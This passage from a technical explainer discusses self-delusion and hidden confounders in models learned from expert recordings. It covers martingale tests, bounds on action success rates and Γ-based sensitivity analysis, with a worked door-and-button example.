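A bigger limitation for detecting self-delusion is that the martingale test compares a model only with its own samples. A perfect model of the prize-or-frog recordings passes because its probability for box 1 rises to 1 in half of its samples and falls to 0 in the other half, so the average stays at 1/2. The stock-trading model from Douglas and colleagues would pass for the same reason.

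Invariance doesn't rule out self-delusion either. In the five-armed bandit with an informed expert, the false evidence for an arm depends only on how often the agent has pulled it. A conditioning model would therefore respond the same way to any two histories with the same totals, yet could still favor the wrong arm forever. To detect self-delusion, a test has to take its outcomes from the real environment, so the developer still needs forced actions.

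### Bounding the effect of what remains hidden

Demonstrations alone generally can't rule out a confounder. A colour-blind person could have produced the same recordings at a door that opens 77% of the time for A and 80% for B, whatever the colour of the light. In that case, conditioning would be exactly right. Knowing the source of the recordings can settle whether there is a confounder. For example, Gasse and colleagues note that a person playing an Atari game can hardly have known more about the console's internal state than its pictures and sound reveal. Recordings from several settings can also help, and *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2024) uses differences between such recordings to look for hidden causes.

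Even with no such knowledge, the recordings limit how wrong a forecast can be. The person pressed A and opened the door in 54% of all cases, and pressed B in 30%. A's true success rate is therefore between 0.54, if A would never have worked in that 30%, and 0.84, if it always would have. The same reasoning gives 0.24 to 0.94 for B. Gasse and colleagues imagine someone who then tries each button ten times and, by bad luck, opens the door only five times with each. That person can raise the estimate for A from 0.5 to at least 0.54, because the recordings rule out a lower rate.

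Such ranges quickly become too wide to be useful as the sequence of actions gets longer. If the recorded person chose the action in question 70% of the time at each of ten steps, the range covers about 97% of the scale.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on the hidden influence. The version in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a number Γ, which is at least 1. Knowing the hidden variable *u* may change the odds of the expert's action by at most a factor of Γ in either direction:

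$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(a \mid h, u)\,/\,[1 - P(a \mid h, u)]}{P(a \mid h)\,/\,[1 - P(a \mid h)]} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

At Γ = 1 there is no confounding. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) shows how Γ limits the weight that each recorded case can have in the corrected average. Applying those limits to the door gives the following ranges for the chance that it opens:

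| Γ | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.66–0.87 |
| 4 | 0.60–0.82 | 0.38–0.91 |
| No limit | 0.54–0.84 | 0.24–0.94 |

B's apparent advantage is fragile because the two ranges overlap even at Γ = 1.2. The table also shows that if Γ is too small, the ranges can exclude the true rates. The light actually changes the odds of pressing A by a factor of up to 3.9, and at Γ = 2 the ranges miss both true rates, 0.60 and 0.40.

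Γ can't be estimated from the recordings. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says it has to come from domain knowledge. A test with candidate hidden information can give a starting point, since it shows how strongly at least one such variable affects the expert's choices. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a narrow range means the estimate is trustworthy despite the confounding, while a wide one means more data is needed. That advice is sound only if Γ is large enough.

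Researchers developed these methods to judge policies from recordings, but Γ also limits self-delusion. If the expert meets the condition at every step, each of the model's own actions can shift its odds between two values of the latent variable by at most a factor of Γ². With Γ = 1.2, ten actions can shift the odds by at most a factor of about 38, and a single observation that is right 99% of the time would outweigh that. With Γ = 2, the limit after ten actions is a factor of about a million.
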